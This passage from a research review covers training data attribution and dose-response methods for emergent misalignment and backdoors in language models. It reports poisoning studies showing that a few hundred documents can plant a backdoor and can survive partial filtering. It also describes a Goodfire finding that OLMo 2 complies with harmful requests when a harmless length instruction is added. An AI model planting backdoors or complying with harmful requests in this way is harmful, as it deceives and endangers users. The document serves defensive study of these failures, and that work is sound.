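The experiments so far compared the extremes of the ranking. Their results would have been much the same if a few examples were decisive, a few counteracted them, and the thousands in between were all alike. To test for this, the EleutherAI researchers sorted the dataset by influence, cut it into ten non-overlapping bins of 590 examples, and trained separate models on each bin.

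Misalignment generally rose from the least influential bin to the most influential, though not at every step. The least influential bin still left the model misaligned, but at a rate about 20 points lower than a random 10 percent of the data did. The most influential bin gave a rate about 20 points higher than the random sample.

A rough calculation shows that this gradient can account for the small effect of deletion. Suppose that the ten bins rise in equal steps from −20 to +20 points, and that a model trained on several bins ends up at their average. The top two bins are then at +20 and +15.6. Without them, the average of the other eight is

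−(20 + 15.6) / 8 = −4.4

This is close to the measured drop of about five points. The same calculation predicts a rise of 4.4 points when the bottom two bins are deleted, about half the measured rise, so simple averaging only partly explains these changes. It also explains why a random 5 percent of the data worked as well as all of it. A random sample has roughly the same average influence as the whole dataset, and once the model has trained enough to learn the behavior, more examples of the same quality add little.

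### Sufficient sets without a small necessary one

If a random 295 examples are enough, the full dataset of 5,900 can be divided into twenty such sets with no overlap. Deleting one set leaves nineteen others. If all the examples were interchangeable, stopping the behavior would take 5,900 − 295 + 1 = 5,606 deletions by the threshold formula *n* − *k* + 1, or 95 percent of the data.

The examples are not interchangeable, but one of the selection experiments comes close to testing whether deleting a particular set abolishes the behavior. Training on only the least influential 5 percent is the same as deleting the most influential 95 percent, or 5,605 examples. The models still gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with less than 5 percent before fine-tuning. If "abolished" means returning to the original model's rate, then even those 5,605 examples were not a necessary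 set.

The cause of emergent misalignment from bad career advice is therefore spread across the fine-tuning data and mostly redundant. Many small sets can produce the behavior, and none that the researchers tested was necessary. Calling any one of them "the examples responsible" would be arbitrary. This is true even of the most influential 5 percent, which raises misalignment more than the others do, because the model would have become misaligned without them.

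### Do models agree on which examples matter?

How influential an example is depends partly on the model being trained. Paulo and colleagues computed influence scores for eleven models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, all of which became misaligned on the same data. For car advice, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was between 0.3 and 0.6. For career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so chance explains only part of the disagreement between models.

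The retraining results were less extreme. When the researchers filtered the training data for OLMo, Qwen 3 8B or Llama 3.1 8B with another model's scores, the difference between deleting the most and the least influential examples usually became smaller but did not disappear. Scores from the same family of models were not reliably better. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, for instance, the 7-billion-parameter model's own scores produced about twice the difference that the 14-billion-parameter model's scores did.

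Readers can see some pattern in the examples. In one of the ten most influential, the answer recommends that a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer spend six months watching home renovation shows and avoid formal education. In one of the ten least influential, the answer recommends beginner's Excel to an experienced business analyst who asked for a rigorous course in risk analysis. Answers with higher influence scores tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate. Choosing data by these qualities changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence score. An example's length and the model's loss on it predicted almost nothing.

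This seems to conflict with a result from Wang and colleagues, who found that datasets of subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than datasets of obviously wrong ones. Grading may explain some of the difference, because their grader counted absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers. The clearest errors could also be the most influential examples within one dataset even if a dataset made entirely of clear errors is no worse overall.

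### Could the scores have missed a decisive set?

A better method than influence scores might still find a small set whose removal would stop the behavior. This objection is serious because the standard formula for the scores assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in a single pass through the data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of influence score on small language models that they had pretrained with and without the examples carrying a particular fact or grammatical construction. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the fact or construction.

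Exact individual effects would not solve the problem either, because examples interact. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that ranking examples one by one can miss the most influential set even in linear regression. If a dataset contains *c* identical copies of an example, removing all of them changes a prediction by

*c*(1 − *h*) / (1 − *ch*)

times as much as removing one. Here *h* is the leverage, which measures how strongly each copy pulls the fitted line toward itself. Adding up individual effects would always give a ratio of 2 for two copies, but the true ratio is 2.25 when *h* is 0.1 and 6 when *h* is 0.4. A pair of examples that each look unimportant can therefore matter more than the two at the top of the ranking. The opposite also happens: removing the two highest-ranked examples together can have less effect than removing one of them.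 Recomputing the effects after each removal catches some of these interactions, but the EleutherAI scores came from a single model trained on all the data.

The ten-bin experiment answers much of this objection, because the bins did not overlap. Suppose a small decisive set existed and lay entirely within one bin. The models trained on the other nine bins still became misaligned, without any examples from that set. The set was therefore not necessary, provided that adding other bad advice would not have removed the misalignment in those models. This argument doesn't depend on the accuracy of the scores.

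The experiment could still have missed a decisive set if its members were spread across all ten bins and a few of them were enough to cause the behavior. Suppose one member is enough and the scores are unrelated to membership, so the members fall into the bins at random. A set of ten would then reach all ten bins only about 0.04 percent of the time, a set of 30 about 63 percent of the time, and a set of 60 about 98 percent of the time. The experiment therefore makes a decisive set of ten very unlikely, but it can't rule out a set of 60, which is 1 percent of the data.

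Such a set would be a concentrated cause, like the ten documents that all state the same invented fact. But the scores would have to not reflect its effect at all while correctly ranking the effects of the other examples across the whole dataset. If the scores reflected even part of its effect, the set would be concentrated in the upper bins, and deleting the top 20 percent would have removed much of it. The gradient across the bins therefore makes a hidden decisive set implausible but does not rule it out.

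### Why fewer unique examples weakened misalignment elsewhere

A random 295 pieces of career advice worked as well as 5,900, whereas Betley and colleagues had found that fewer unique examples of insecure code caused less misalignment. These results conflict less than they seem to because the training differed. Betley and colleagues repeated their smaller subsets to keep the number of training steps fixed, while training on the 295 pieces of advice used each one once, for about 18 updates.

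The EleutherAI experiment with repetition is therefore the closer comparison. In it, the most influential 1 to 5 percent of examples recovered a large part of the full dataset's effect, whereas a selected 5 percent could exceed that effect without the added repetition. This is consistent with repetition weakening the effect, but the experiment did not isolate repetition as the cause.

The training data probably matters as well. Many of the 44 test questions are requests for advice, such as what to do about chest pain or a burning pan of oil, and the models gave misaligned answers most often on these. Bad career advice resembles these questions more than insecure code does. Wang and colleagues also found less misalignment from insecure code than from any of their advice datasets, though they attributed this to how they generated the data. A few hundred examples might be enough when the behavior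 only has to generalize to similar questions, while code might need more variety.

The models differed too. Betley and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-4o, which is much more capable than OLMo 3 7B. Nobody has published both experiments on the same model and data.

The disagreement matters little for the question of responsibility. The insecure code examples may act more cumulatively and the bad advice examples more redundantly, but in both cases, deleting a few hundred of the 6,000 examples would probably still leave a misaligned model.

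### Harmful examples among benign ones

Every training example in the main EleutherAI experiment was harmful, so the experiment can't show how many harmful examples would be enough if they were mixed into a large benign corpus.

The researchers also ran a smaller test on a mixture of half good and half bad career advice. Training on a random 20 percent of the mixture still produced a misaligned model, but training on the least influential 20 percent, almost all of which was good advice, produced no misalignment. In the all-harmful dataset, even examples with low influence scores had been harmful, so a low score means an example is harmless only if the dataset contains harmless examples.

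In this mixture, WildGuard scored an example of bad advice higher than an example of good advice in 99.98 percent of random pairs, compared with 91.71 percent for the influence scores. Yet when the researchers deleted the 20 percent of examples that each method scored highest, deleting by influence score left slightly less misalignment. It removed fewer bad examples overall but more of the ones that contributed most to the misalignment.

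In *Concept Influence* (February 2026), Kowal, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets of political opinions, medical advice, code and grade-school math. Half of each dataset was benign, and the other half was biased, dangerous, insecure or wrong. The researchers ranked the examples by several methods, including ordinary influence scores and a version that measures influence on an internal direction associated with evil behavior. They then retrained the models, and a language model rated how evil the answers were from 0 to 100.

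Deleting the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the evil score in every setting. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could make a model much more evil than training on the whole mixture, raising the score from about 1 to about 10 for insecure code. Kowal and colleagues conclude that a small fraction of the data can dominate misalignment.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The whole mixture was half benign, while a selection from the top of a good ranking would be almost entirely harmful. The increase may therefore come from removing the benign examples rather than from anything special about the chosen ones. A random 10 to 20 percent taken only from the harmful half would be the right comparison. The result shows that a small selection is enough once the benign data is gone, which the EleutherAI experiment also found. The two studies are not independent,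 since Paulo and Jaburi worked on both.

The disagreement between ranking methods is more informative. Ordinary influence scores and the version based on an internal direction both changed the models' behavior in the expected way, but the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. If a single small set were responsible, we would expect two working methods to agree more closely on which examples belong to it.

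Rosser and Lee show in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* how much harmful data may have to be removed before the behavior stops. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each filtering method to select 6,000 of the 12,000 examples for deletion and retrained on the rest.

| How they chose the deletions | Harmful examples left, out of 6,000 remaining | Misaligned answers |
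|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Influence scores (EK-FAC) | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Similarity of changes in activations | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| A simple classifier on activations | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| A language model that read each example | 163 | 0% |

Without any deletions, the misalignment rate was 18.72 percent. Deleting the examples picked by influence scores worked little better than deleting examples at random, even though it removed 71 percent of the harmful ones. The method that compared changes in activations left more harmful examples behind, yet the resulting misalignment rate was half as high. These results confirm that the choice of examples matters as well as their number, and that influence scores can be a poor way to choose them. There was a much better set to delete, consistent with the objection about imperfect scores, but it was not small. Deleting the examples picked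 by the language model stopped the behavior, and those included 97 percent of the harmful data.

The last row of the table also shows that 163 harmful examples among 5,837 benign ones caused no measurable misalignment, whereas 295 were enough on their own. The benign data isn't necessarily the reason for the difference, because there were fewer harmful examples, the subject was finance, and the examples the language model missed were probably the mildest.

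A model that shows no misalignment on ordinary questions may still be misaligned when given a cue, as in the recipe experiment by Dubiński and colleagues. The influence scores described above would be hard to use in this case, because they compare misaligned with aligned answers to the same question. If a model answers every test question well, all the weights are close to zero and the scores can't trace the misalignment to any examples. Researchers would have to find the cue before they could ask which examples caused the behavior.

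## How should a dose-response experiment be designed and read?

Many of the results so far are hard to interpret because two quantities changed together. In the main backdoor experiment, larger models also trained on more text, and in most mixtures of good and bad advice, raising the share of bad answers also raised their number. To separate the effects of such quantities, researchers need to change one at a time. To find which examples in a real dataset caused the behavior, they also need to delete examples and retrain, because a dose-response curve cannot identify them.

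### Crossing target count with background size

Researchers choose several numbers of target examples and several sizes of background data, then train a model on every combination. The results at each background size form a dose-response curve. If the curve stays in place as the background grows, the effect depends on the number of target examples. If it moves toward higher counts, the background data is weakening the effect of the target examples.

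Pallakonda and colleagues arranged their 161 runs in a grid like this. They took each dataset from the start of the same shuffled list, so every larger dataset contained all the smaller ones. Two neighboring doses then differ only in the examples added, which removes one source of noise. But if the first 500 examples happen to be unusually weak, every dose includes them. Reshuffling the list for some of the runs would average this out.

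The doses should increase by a constant factor, and that factor limits how small a difference the experiment can detect. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) compares how many examples an attacker needs to plant a backdoor with how many labeled examples a defender needs to learn to recognize its trigger. The doses were 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000, and the two sides' medians never differed by more than one step. But if one side first succeeds at 100 and the other at 300, the true requirements could be nearly equal or almost tenfold apart.

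A fine grid takes many training runs, so researchers can first run a coarse one and then add doses and repeat runs where the behavior appears. Souly and colleagues did this on a small scale for language switching in GPT-3.5-turbo. On the two smaller datasets, they ran most doses twice and those around the transition three times.

Researchers also have to decide what kind of background data to add. When Souly and colleagues enlarged the fine-tuning dataset for Llama a hundredfold, almost all the added examples were harmless instructions. The number of refusal examples rose only with the number of poisoned examples. The near-constant number of poisoned examples needed to install the backdoor therefore shows that harmless instructions hardly interfere with it. It doesn't show what would happen if the refusal examples grew a hundredfold while the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. A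 full design would vary neutral and opposing background data separately.

### Keeping the rest of training the same

Every run should use the same learning rate, batch size and way of ordering the examples, since the learning rate alone can change the required count severalfold. The number of training steps is harder to hold fixed. In the simplest form of training, which Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, use to analyze what removing an example does, one step changes the parameters from *θ* to

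*θ* − (*η*/*B*) · (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_*B*)

Here *η* is the learning rate, *B* is the batch size and *gᵢ* is the gradient of the loss on the *i*-th example in the batch. The total number of exposures is the number of steps times *B*. If researchers add background examples and train on each one once, they have to increase either the number of steps or the batch size.

Suppose researchers make the background data ten times larger and keep the number of steps constant by making the batches ten times larger. Each target example now moves the parameters a tenth as far. A backdoor could then need about ten times as many target examples even if the background data didn't counteract it, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the target examples' share of the training data matters. Optimizers that rescale each update can reduce this effect but may not remove it.

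Keeping the batch size fixed and letting training run longer is better. To check whether longer training alone changes the result, researchers can repeat the small background dataset ten times while still using each target example once. This control has as many steps as the run with ten times more background data. If both runs need the same number of target examples to produce the behavior, any change from the original run comes from the amount of training rather than the variety of the background data.

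The number of unique target examples needs a comparison of its own. The rates in this table are invented to show how it works:

| Unique target examples | Times each is read | Exposures | Rate if only exposures matter | Rate if only unique examples matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 60% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 60% | 60% |

The experiment needs a run that trains on 100 target examples ten times each. Without it, it is impossible to tell whether 1,000 examples worked better because more of them were distinct or because the model trained on target data more often. That run should repeat only the target examples, since extra passes through the whole dataset would repeat the background data too.

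A further run could test whether new wording alone is enough by training on 1,000 paraphrases of the same 100 examples. If this did no better than repeating the 100 examples ten times, the benefit of the 1,000 original examples would have to come from their content.

### Seeds and test prompts

Near the dose where a behavior first appears, runs that differ only in their random seed can give opposite results. Even ten successes in twenty runs leave the true success rate anywhere between about 27 and 73 percent. A more efficient approach is to fit one equation to all the runs in the grid, such as

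ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* ln *n* + *c* ln *N*

where *P* is the probability that a run produces the behavior, *n* is the number of target examples, *N* is the number of background examples, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. If *c* is zero, only the count matters. If *c* equals −*b*, the last two terms combine into *b* ln(*n*/*N*), and only the ratio of target to background data matters.

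Researchers should test each model on groups of prompts that vary in how closely they resemble the training data, and plot a separate curve for each group. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment appears more readily when the test prompts share the training prompts' underlying structure, and when they leave more room for a coherent harmful answer. A single average over all prompts therefore depends on how many of each kind the test includes. Background data may also affect each curve differently. In the insecure-code mixtures, for instance, harmless chat removed nearly all the misalignment on ordinary questions but left much of it on prompts with a coding cue.

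For a backdoor, the equivalent is to test prompts that contain the trigger, a similar-looking phrase or neither. Souly and colleagues did this after training Pythia on a few batches of purely poisoned text. The model behaved normally on prompts with neither but sometimes switched languages after the similar phrase. This error soon became rarer when training continued on clean text, so how specific a backdoor seems can depend on when researchers test it.

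### Measuring how the required count grows

Suppose researchers have run such a grid for two behaviors, A and B. They define half strength as the rate midway between the rate in a model trained only on background data and the highest rate the behavior reaches. The following numbers are invented.

| Background examples | A: target examples for half strength | A: share of all data | B: target examples for half strength | B: share of all data |
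|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 120 | 10.7% | 100 | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 125 | 1.2% | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| 100,000 | 130 | 0.13% | 10,000 | 9.1% |

To summarize each behavior in one number, plot the logarithm of the required count against the logarithm of the background size and take the slope of the best-fitting line. With three evenly spaced points, the slope is the difference between the last and first values divided by the distance between them. Using logarithms to base 10,

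slope for A = (log 130 − log 120) / (5 − 3) = (2.114 − 2.079) / 2 ≈ 0.02

slope for B = (log 10,000 − log 100) / (5 − 3) = (4 − 2) / 2 = 1

This slope is the reference's summary statistic, not a standard measure. A slope of 0 means the required count doesn't depend on the background, and a slope of 1 means it grows in proportion to it. If researchers fit the equation above to their runs, they can compute the slope as −*c*/*b*. In that case, half strength means that half the runs produce the behavior.

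For behavior A, the slope implies that about 130 examples can have a large effect in a dataset of 100,000, and that adding harmless data of the same kind would be a poor defense. It doesn't imply that 130 examples caused the behavior in any existing dataset, or that 130 would be enough with another learning rate or model.

For behavior B, the slope implies that no fixed number of examples works at every background size. A small number can still be enough in some cases, as 100 were with 1,000 background examples. The slope doesn't show whether the examples have to be diverse.

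Neither slope can safely be extended far beyond the tested range. In the toy model of forgetting described earlier, where each training example erases a fraction *δ* of what the model has learned from the target examples, the required count is

*n* = *n*₀ · *δN* / (1 − *e*^(−*δN*))

where *n*₀ is the count needed without forgetting. With *n*₀ = 120 and *δ* = 0.00000164, the formula gives 120, 121 and 130 examples at the three background sizes, almost the same as behavior A. At 10 million background examples, it gives about 2,000, while a straight line with A's slope gives 141. To distinguish the two within the tested range, researchers would have to notice a difference of four examples at the middle size.

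### How well do the published experiments determine the slope?

Published experiments measure the slope much less precisely than the invented experiment does. Suppose researchers know only that the required count lies between the same two limits for the smallest and largest backgrounds. If *r* is the ratio of the upper limit to the lower and *R* is the ratio of the largest background size to the smallest, the slope could be anywhere between −log *r* / log *R* and +log *r* / log *R*.

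In the main pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded at every model size, so *r* is 2.5. The amount of training text grew about 22-fold across those sizes, so the slope lies between −0.30 and 0.30. At a slope of 0.30, an attacker would need twice as many documents for each tenfold increase in the corpus. The three doses alone therefore don't rule out a noticeable effect of background size.

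When the backdoor appears is more informative. The smallest model began producing gibberish after about 190 poisoned documents and the largest after about 145, which gives a slope of about −0.09. But this slope combines the effects of more text and larger models.

For language switching in GPT-3.5-turbo, success reached 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all three dataset sizes. With *r* = 1.8 and *R* = 100, the slope lies between −0.13 and 0.13, which rules out a requirement that grows in proportion to the dataset. This range is too wide to distinguish a slope of 0.02 from one of 0.1, which would matter for very large datasets. If the background data grew a millionfold, a slope of 0.02 would raise the required count by about a third, while a slope of 0.1 would quadruple it.

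In the equation that Souly and colleagues fitted to the Llama results, the count needed for 80 percent success rises from 30 to 34 as the total number of examples grows from 1,000 to 100,000, a slope of about 0.02. The count needed for half of the maximum rate rises from 15 to 19, a slope of about 0.04. The slopes differ because the equation adds about 3.4 examples over this range at any success rate, which is a larger proportion of a smaller count. A slope therefore means little unless researchers state the level of behavior at which they measured it.

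Pallakonda and colleagues varied the background size only fourfold. Over that range, a slope of 0.2 would raise the required count by just 32 percent, which would be hard to detect when runs with the same data differ so much. A wide range of background sizes is more useful for estimating the slope than many closely spaced ones.

### Why adding examples cannot identify the responsible set

Suppose a developer finds behavior A in a dataset with about 10,000 background examples, and an adding experiment has shown that 125 examples of a certain kind are enough to produce it at half strength. The dataset might contain exactly 125 of them, so that deleting any one would bring the behavior just below half strength. It might contain 500, so that the developer would have to delete 376 to get the same effect. Or it might contain none, and the behavior might come from thousands of other examples that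 each teach it weakly. The adding experiment would give the same result in all three cases, because researchers ran it on background data that didn't produce the behavior.

A planted backdoor can cause the same confusion. Souly and colleagues poisoned some of their models with 500 documents, although the smallest number that works is probably between 100 and 250. To stop the backdoor, a defender would have to delete 251 of the 500 documents if 250 are needed, or 400 if 101 are enough. The backdoor would therefore survive the deletion of 50 to 80 percent of the documents that caused it, depending on the true threshold.

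Suppose a corpus of billions of tokens contains 500 poisoned documents, and a defender removes the 71 percent that a detection method finds. This is the same proportion of harmful examples that influence scores identified in Rosser and Lee's mixture. About 145 poisoned documents would remain, and the backdoor might or might not survive. A less accurate method that found 40 percent would leave 300, more than enough for the backdoor to survive. After several such failures, the defender might conclude that the cause is distributed, even though 500 documents in a corpus of that size are a concentrated cause by the definition used here.

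Random deletion can reveal the mistake. If a fixed count of *k* target documents is enough and the corpus contains *n*, the behavior should persist until random deletion leaves less than a fraction *k*/*n* of the whole corpus. With *k* = 150 and *n* = 500, it should persist until about 70 percent of the corpus is deleted. In the redundant case described at the start, where 10 of 200,000 target documents are enough, it should persist even after more than 99.99 percent is deleted. A developer who knows *k* from an adding experiment can estimate *n* without identifying any target documents, by dividing *k* by the fraction of the corpus left when the behavior disappears. If *k* is 150 and that fraction is 30 percent, *n* is about 150/0.3, or 500.

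This estimate holds only if the slope is near zero. Random deletion barely changes the share of target examples, so a behavior with a slope of 1 should survive until too little data is left to train on. The developer also shouldn't repeat the remaining documents to make up for the shorter training, because this would restore the exposures to target documents that the deletion removed.

### Removing ranked examples

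Once researchers have the random-deletion curve, they should delete the same numbers of examples in order of estimated importance and retrain. If the source of the behavior is known, it helps to first delete all the examples responsible. When Rosser and Lee removed all 6,000 harmful examples from their mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary conversations, misalignment fell to zero, so they knew that a perfect ranking could succeed. Researchers have no such benchmark when the behavior wasn't deliberately planted.

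Researchers also need to check that the retrained model learned everything else the fine-tuning was meant to teach. In one of Rosser and Lee's other runs, deleting the examples picked by a classifier appeared to remove a behavior. But the retrained model's other behaviors also all resembled those of the model before fine-tuning, which suggests that the fine-tuning had gone badly.

The ranking itself needs testing. Bae and colleagues use the linear datamodeling score, for which researchers retrain models on random subsets of the training data and add up the scores of the examples in each subset. The metric is the rank correlation, across subsets, between these totals and the behavior of the retrained models. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets and retrained 5 to 100 times on each to average out random variation between runs, for a total of 500 to 10,000 training runs.

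A high score on this test doesn't guarantee that a method can find a concentrated cause. Suppose ten documents state the same invented fact, and any one of them is enough to teach it. A random half of the data omits all ten only about once in 1,000 draws, so models trained on 100 such subsets would probably all learn the fact. A method could therefore score highly without being tested on what happens when all ten are removed. For this reason, Bae and colleagues also delete the highest-ranked examples and check whether the retrained models' predictions change on average.

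Models trained in stages pose another problem. Standard influence scores assume that the final model is the best fit to all its training data, but a model can partly forget an early stage while training on a later one. If the target examples were in the early stage, the ranking can be wrong even without redundancy. Bae and colleagues propose a method that uses a handful of saved checkpoints to estimate how an example's effect changes over the rest of training.

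Researchers can sometimes reverse examples instead of deleting them. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a test on the language model OLMo 2, in a training stage where the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as preferred. The researchers ranked the pairs, then either deleted the top 30,000 or swapped which answer was marked as preferred, and repeated the stage from the same starting checkpoint. According to *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (2026), deletion reduced the harmful behavior by 63 percent and swapping by 78 percent.

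Swapping keeps the number of examples and steps unchanged, which makes the comparison with the original training cleaner. But a swapped pair trains the model against the behavior, so the larger reduction doesn't show that the 30,000 pairs were more responsible for it. Swapping enough pairs that didn't help cause the behavior might also suppress it, so deletion is the more direct test of whether the pairs were necessary.

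### Matching the results to a cause

Adding and removing experiments together can support one of the three kinds of cause, but each pattern has another possible explanation.

| Pattern | Cause it suggests | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A small count is enough at every background size. Deleting one small set abolishes the behavior, but random deletions of the same size don't. | Concentrated | The retrained model failed to learn properly, or the result came from an unlucky seed. |
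| A small count is enough, but the behavior survives every small deletion. | Redundant distributed | The cause is concentrated, but the ranking found only part of it. |
| The required count grows with the background, and no small set is enough in the full corpus. | Cumulative distributed | Small doses had too few exposures, or larger batches weakened each example. |

If the cause appears concentrated in a few examples, researchers can repeat the deletion with new seeds and test the model's other abilities. If the cause appears redundant, they can measure how much random deletion it takes to stop the behavior, since an over-planted backdoor should stop working after much less deletion than a behavior with thousands of interchangeable examples. If the cause appears cumulative, they can repeat the small set until it has as many exposures as a larger dose that worked. If the behavior then appears,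 the small set was enough when repeated.

### Misleading averages and cutoffs

Averaging over several runs can make an all-or-nothing behavior look gradual. Suppose a backdoor's success rate is either 0 or 100 percent in every run, and that 2, 5 and 8 runs out of 10 succeed at three increasing doses. The averages are 20, 50 and 80 percent, as though each added example strengthened the backdoor a little. But an attacker using the middle dose would have an even chance of getting a complete backdoor or none at all.

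A median has the opposite problem, because it can make the transition look more abrupt than it is for a single run. If each run has a 20 percent chance of success, the median of five runs is a success only 6 percent of the time, and if each has an 80 percent chance, it is a success 94 percent of the time. Souly and colleagues reported medians of five runs for Llama, so their results may have this problem. Plotting every run avoids both problems.

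The measure of success can also make a gradual change look like a threshold. For example, a backdoor might count as successful only if the model reproduces a 20-token phrase exactly. Suppose the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly with dose, from 80 to 90, 95 and 99 percent. If the tokens are independent, the chance of producing the whole phrase rises from 1 to 12, 36 and 82 percent. Recording the probability of each token would show that the model learned the behavior gradually, whereas the success rate alone might suggest that it learned the behavior suddenly at a certain dose.

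The cutoff researchers choose for success can change their conclusion about what a behavior depends on. Souly and colleagues counted a perplexity increase above 50 as success, and all their models trained with 250 poisoned documents passed easily. With a cutoff of 300, the smallest model would have failed, because its perplexity rose by only about 240, while the three larger models would still have passed. Small models would then have seemed to need more poisoned documents than large ones.

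Cutoffs matter just as much when researchers remove examples. Deleting the most influential 95 percent of the bad career advice still left about 20 percent of answers misaligned. Those examples were a necessary set if "abolished" means that misalignment falls below half strength, about 25 percent here, but not if it means a return to the original rate.

### A count belongs to an experiment

A count such as 250 examples applies only to the behavior, model and training recipe it was measured on, as the *SilentCall* and learning-rate results showed. It also depends heavily on the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* tested triggers made of one to ten separate strings, all of which had to be in the prompt to activate the backdoor, with five seeds at each dose. With nine strings, some runs failed to learn the backdoor accurately enough even with 10,000 examples, and with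 ten strings, most failed. One reason may be that the model has to learn not to respond when only some of the strings are present.

Researchers should record a run that still fails at 10,000 examples as requiring more than 10,000. Dropping the failed runs and averaging only the successful ones would underestimate the requirement, most of all for the triggers that are hardest to learn. It would also bias the slope for background size, because failures would be most common at the largest backgrounds. A behavior whose required count grew with the corpus could then appear to need a constant number of examples.

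## Can these experiments explain behaviors that nobody planted?

Researchers who plant a behavior know which training examples cause it, but those who notice an unwanted behavior in a released model have to guess. A wrong guess can make a behavior caused by a few examples look like it was caused by many. Suppose 500 of a model's million training examples make it flatter its users, and all 500 are reviews of amateur poems. A researcher who suspects conversations about relationships could delete 50,000 of those, see no change, and wrongly conclude that no small set of examples causes the flattery.

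### The order of work

Researchers first have to define the behavior precisely enough to measure it, with a set of test prompts, a way to grade the answers and a cutoff. They then run the test on checkpoints from before and after each training stage to find the stage where the behavior appeared.

Next, they rank that stage's examples by how much each probably contributed, using influence scores or another method. They delete or relabel increasingly large portions from the top of the ranking, rerunning the stage from its starting checkpoint each time. For every portion, they also train a control model with the same number of randomly chosen examples deleted or relabeled.

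The prompts used for ranking should differ from those used for testing, because the ranking may pick out examples that affect only the prompts it was based on. Trying several ranking methods that work differently also helps, since one method may rank highly a set of examples that another misses.

### What a rerun requires

This procedure needs the stage's training data, starting checkpoint and training code, as well as enough money to repeat the stage many times. Many developers publish only a finished model, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes all of these materials for its OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes one generation, released with its full training data, code and thousands of checkpoints, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the next.

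Post-training for these models has three main stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, to make the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training favors those that score well.

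The public datasets are large. For OLMo 2 7B, *mSFT* (2026) counts 939,334 supervised fine-tuning examples and 366,700 preference pairs. For the Olmo 3 recipe, Tice and colleagues give about 2.1 million examples and 150,000 pairs. Some of the sources they list would be natural groups to delete. For example, 302,406 of the fine-tuning examples are real user conversations from a collection called WildChat, while only 69 are in a group labeled "Hardcoded".

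Ettinger and colleagues report how many processors they used for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model, and for how long. They price an hour on one H100, the processor they used, at $2. The table uses these figures to estimate the cost of one run of each stage:

| Stage | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main phase of pretraining | about 977,000 | $1.95 million |
| Supervised fine-tuning | about 9,200 | $18,000 |
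| DPO | at most 1,150 | $2,300 |
| Later 21-day extension of reinforcement learning | about 113,000 | $226,000 |

One DPO run costs less than 1/800 as much as pretraining, so researchers can afford to repeat it dozens of times. Runs on smaller models cost even less. In *WildTrace* (2026), an outside group reran all three post-training stages for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and needed only eight GPUs for DPO. Evaluation adds to the cost. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), a series of DPO experiments with Olmo 3's preference data and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model took 1,578 H100 hours of training and another 500 of evaluation.

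Reinforcement learning can cost more to study this way, and it is also harder because the model learns from answers it writes during training. Deleting a prompt changes the model slightly, which changes its answers to later prompts, so researchers can't remove one example without changing the others.

Researchers can now use models other than OLMo. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release with data mixtures, code and checkpoints from every major stage. According to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*, the K2 Horizon models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters, also come with training data and intermediate checkpoints.

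### An unplanted behavior in OLMo 2

In the Goodfire test on OLMo 2 described in the previous section, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri reduced a harmful behavior by deleting or swapping preference pairs. They call the behavior distractor-triggered compliance. The model refuses a harmful request but sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". This resembles a backdoor, although no one chose the trigger and ordinary users add such instructions all the time.

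Xiao and Aranguri found the behavior without looking for it specifically. They compared the model's answers to real user prompts before and after DPO, and grouped the changes with the preference pairs that seemed to encourage them. One group contained harmful prompts that the model had refused before DPO and answered afterward. In the matching training pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused.

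Ai2 created these pairs automatically by sampling answers from 20 language models and having GPT-4o grade them. The highest-scoring answer became the accepted one, even when it complied with a request that the model should have refused. Some of the pairs are mild, such as one whose accepted answer calls the target "dumber than a turnip" after the user asks for an insult in medieval British style.

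Xiao and Aranguri measured the behavior by sampling 100 answers to each of 120 harmful requests with distractors. A language model graded the answers, and a human annotator agreed with 90.6 percent of its grades in a sample of 500. OLMo 2 7B almost never complied before DPO, but gave harmful answers 7.63 percent of the time afterward. The rate was about 25 percent in the 32-billion-parameter version.

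Their main ranking method compares activations. For each preference pair, they subtracted the model's average activations on the rejected answer from those on the accepted answer. They then took 150 separate prompts that showed the behavior, computed the same difference between harmful answers and refusals, and averaged the results into a single direction. A pair ranked highly if its difference was close to this direction. They also ranked the pairs by influence scores, and by how much more toxic a language model judged the accepted answer than the rejected one.

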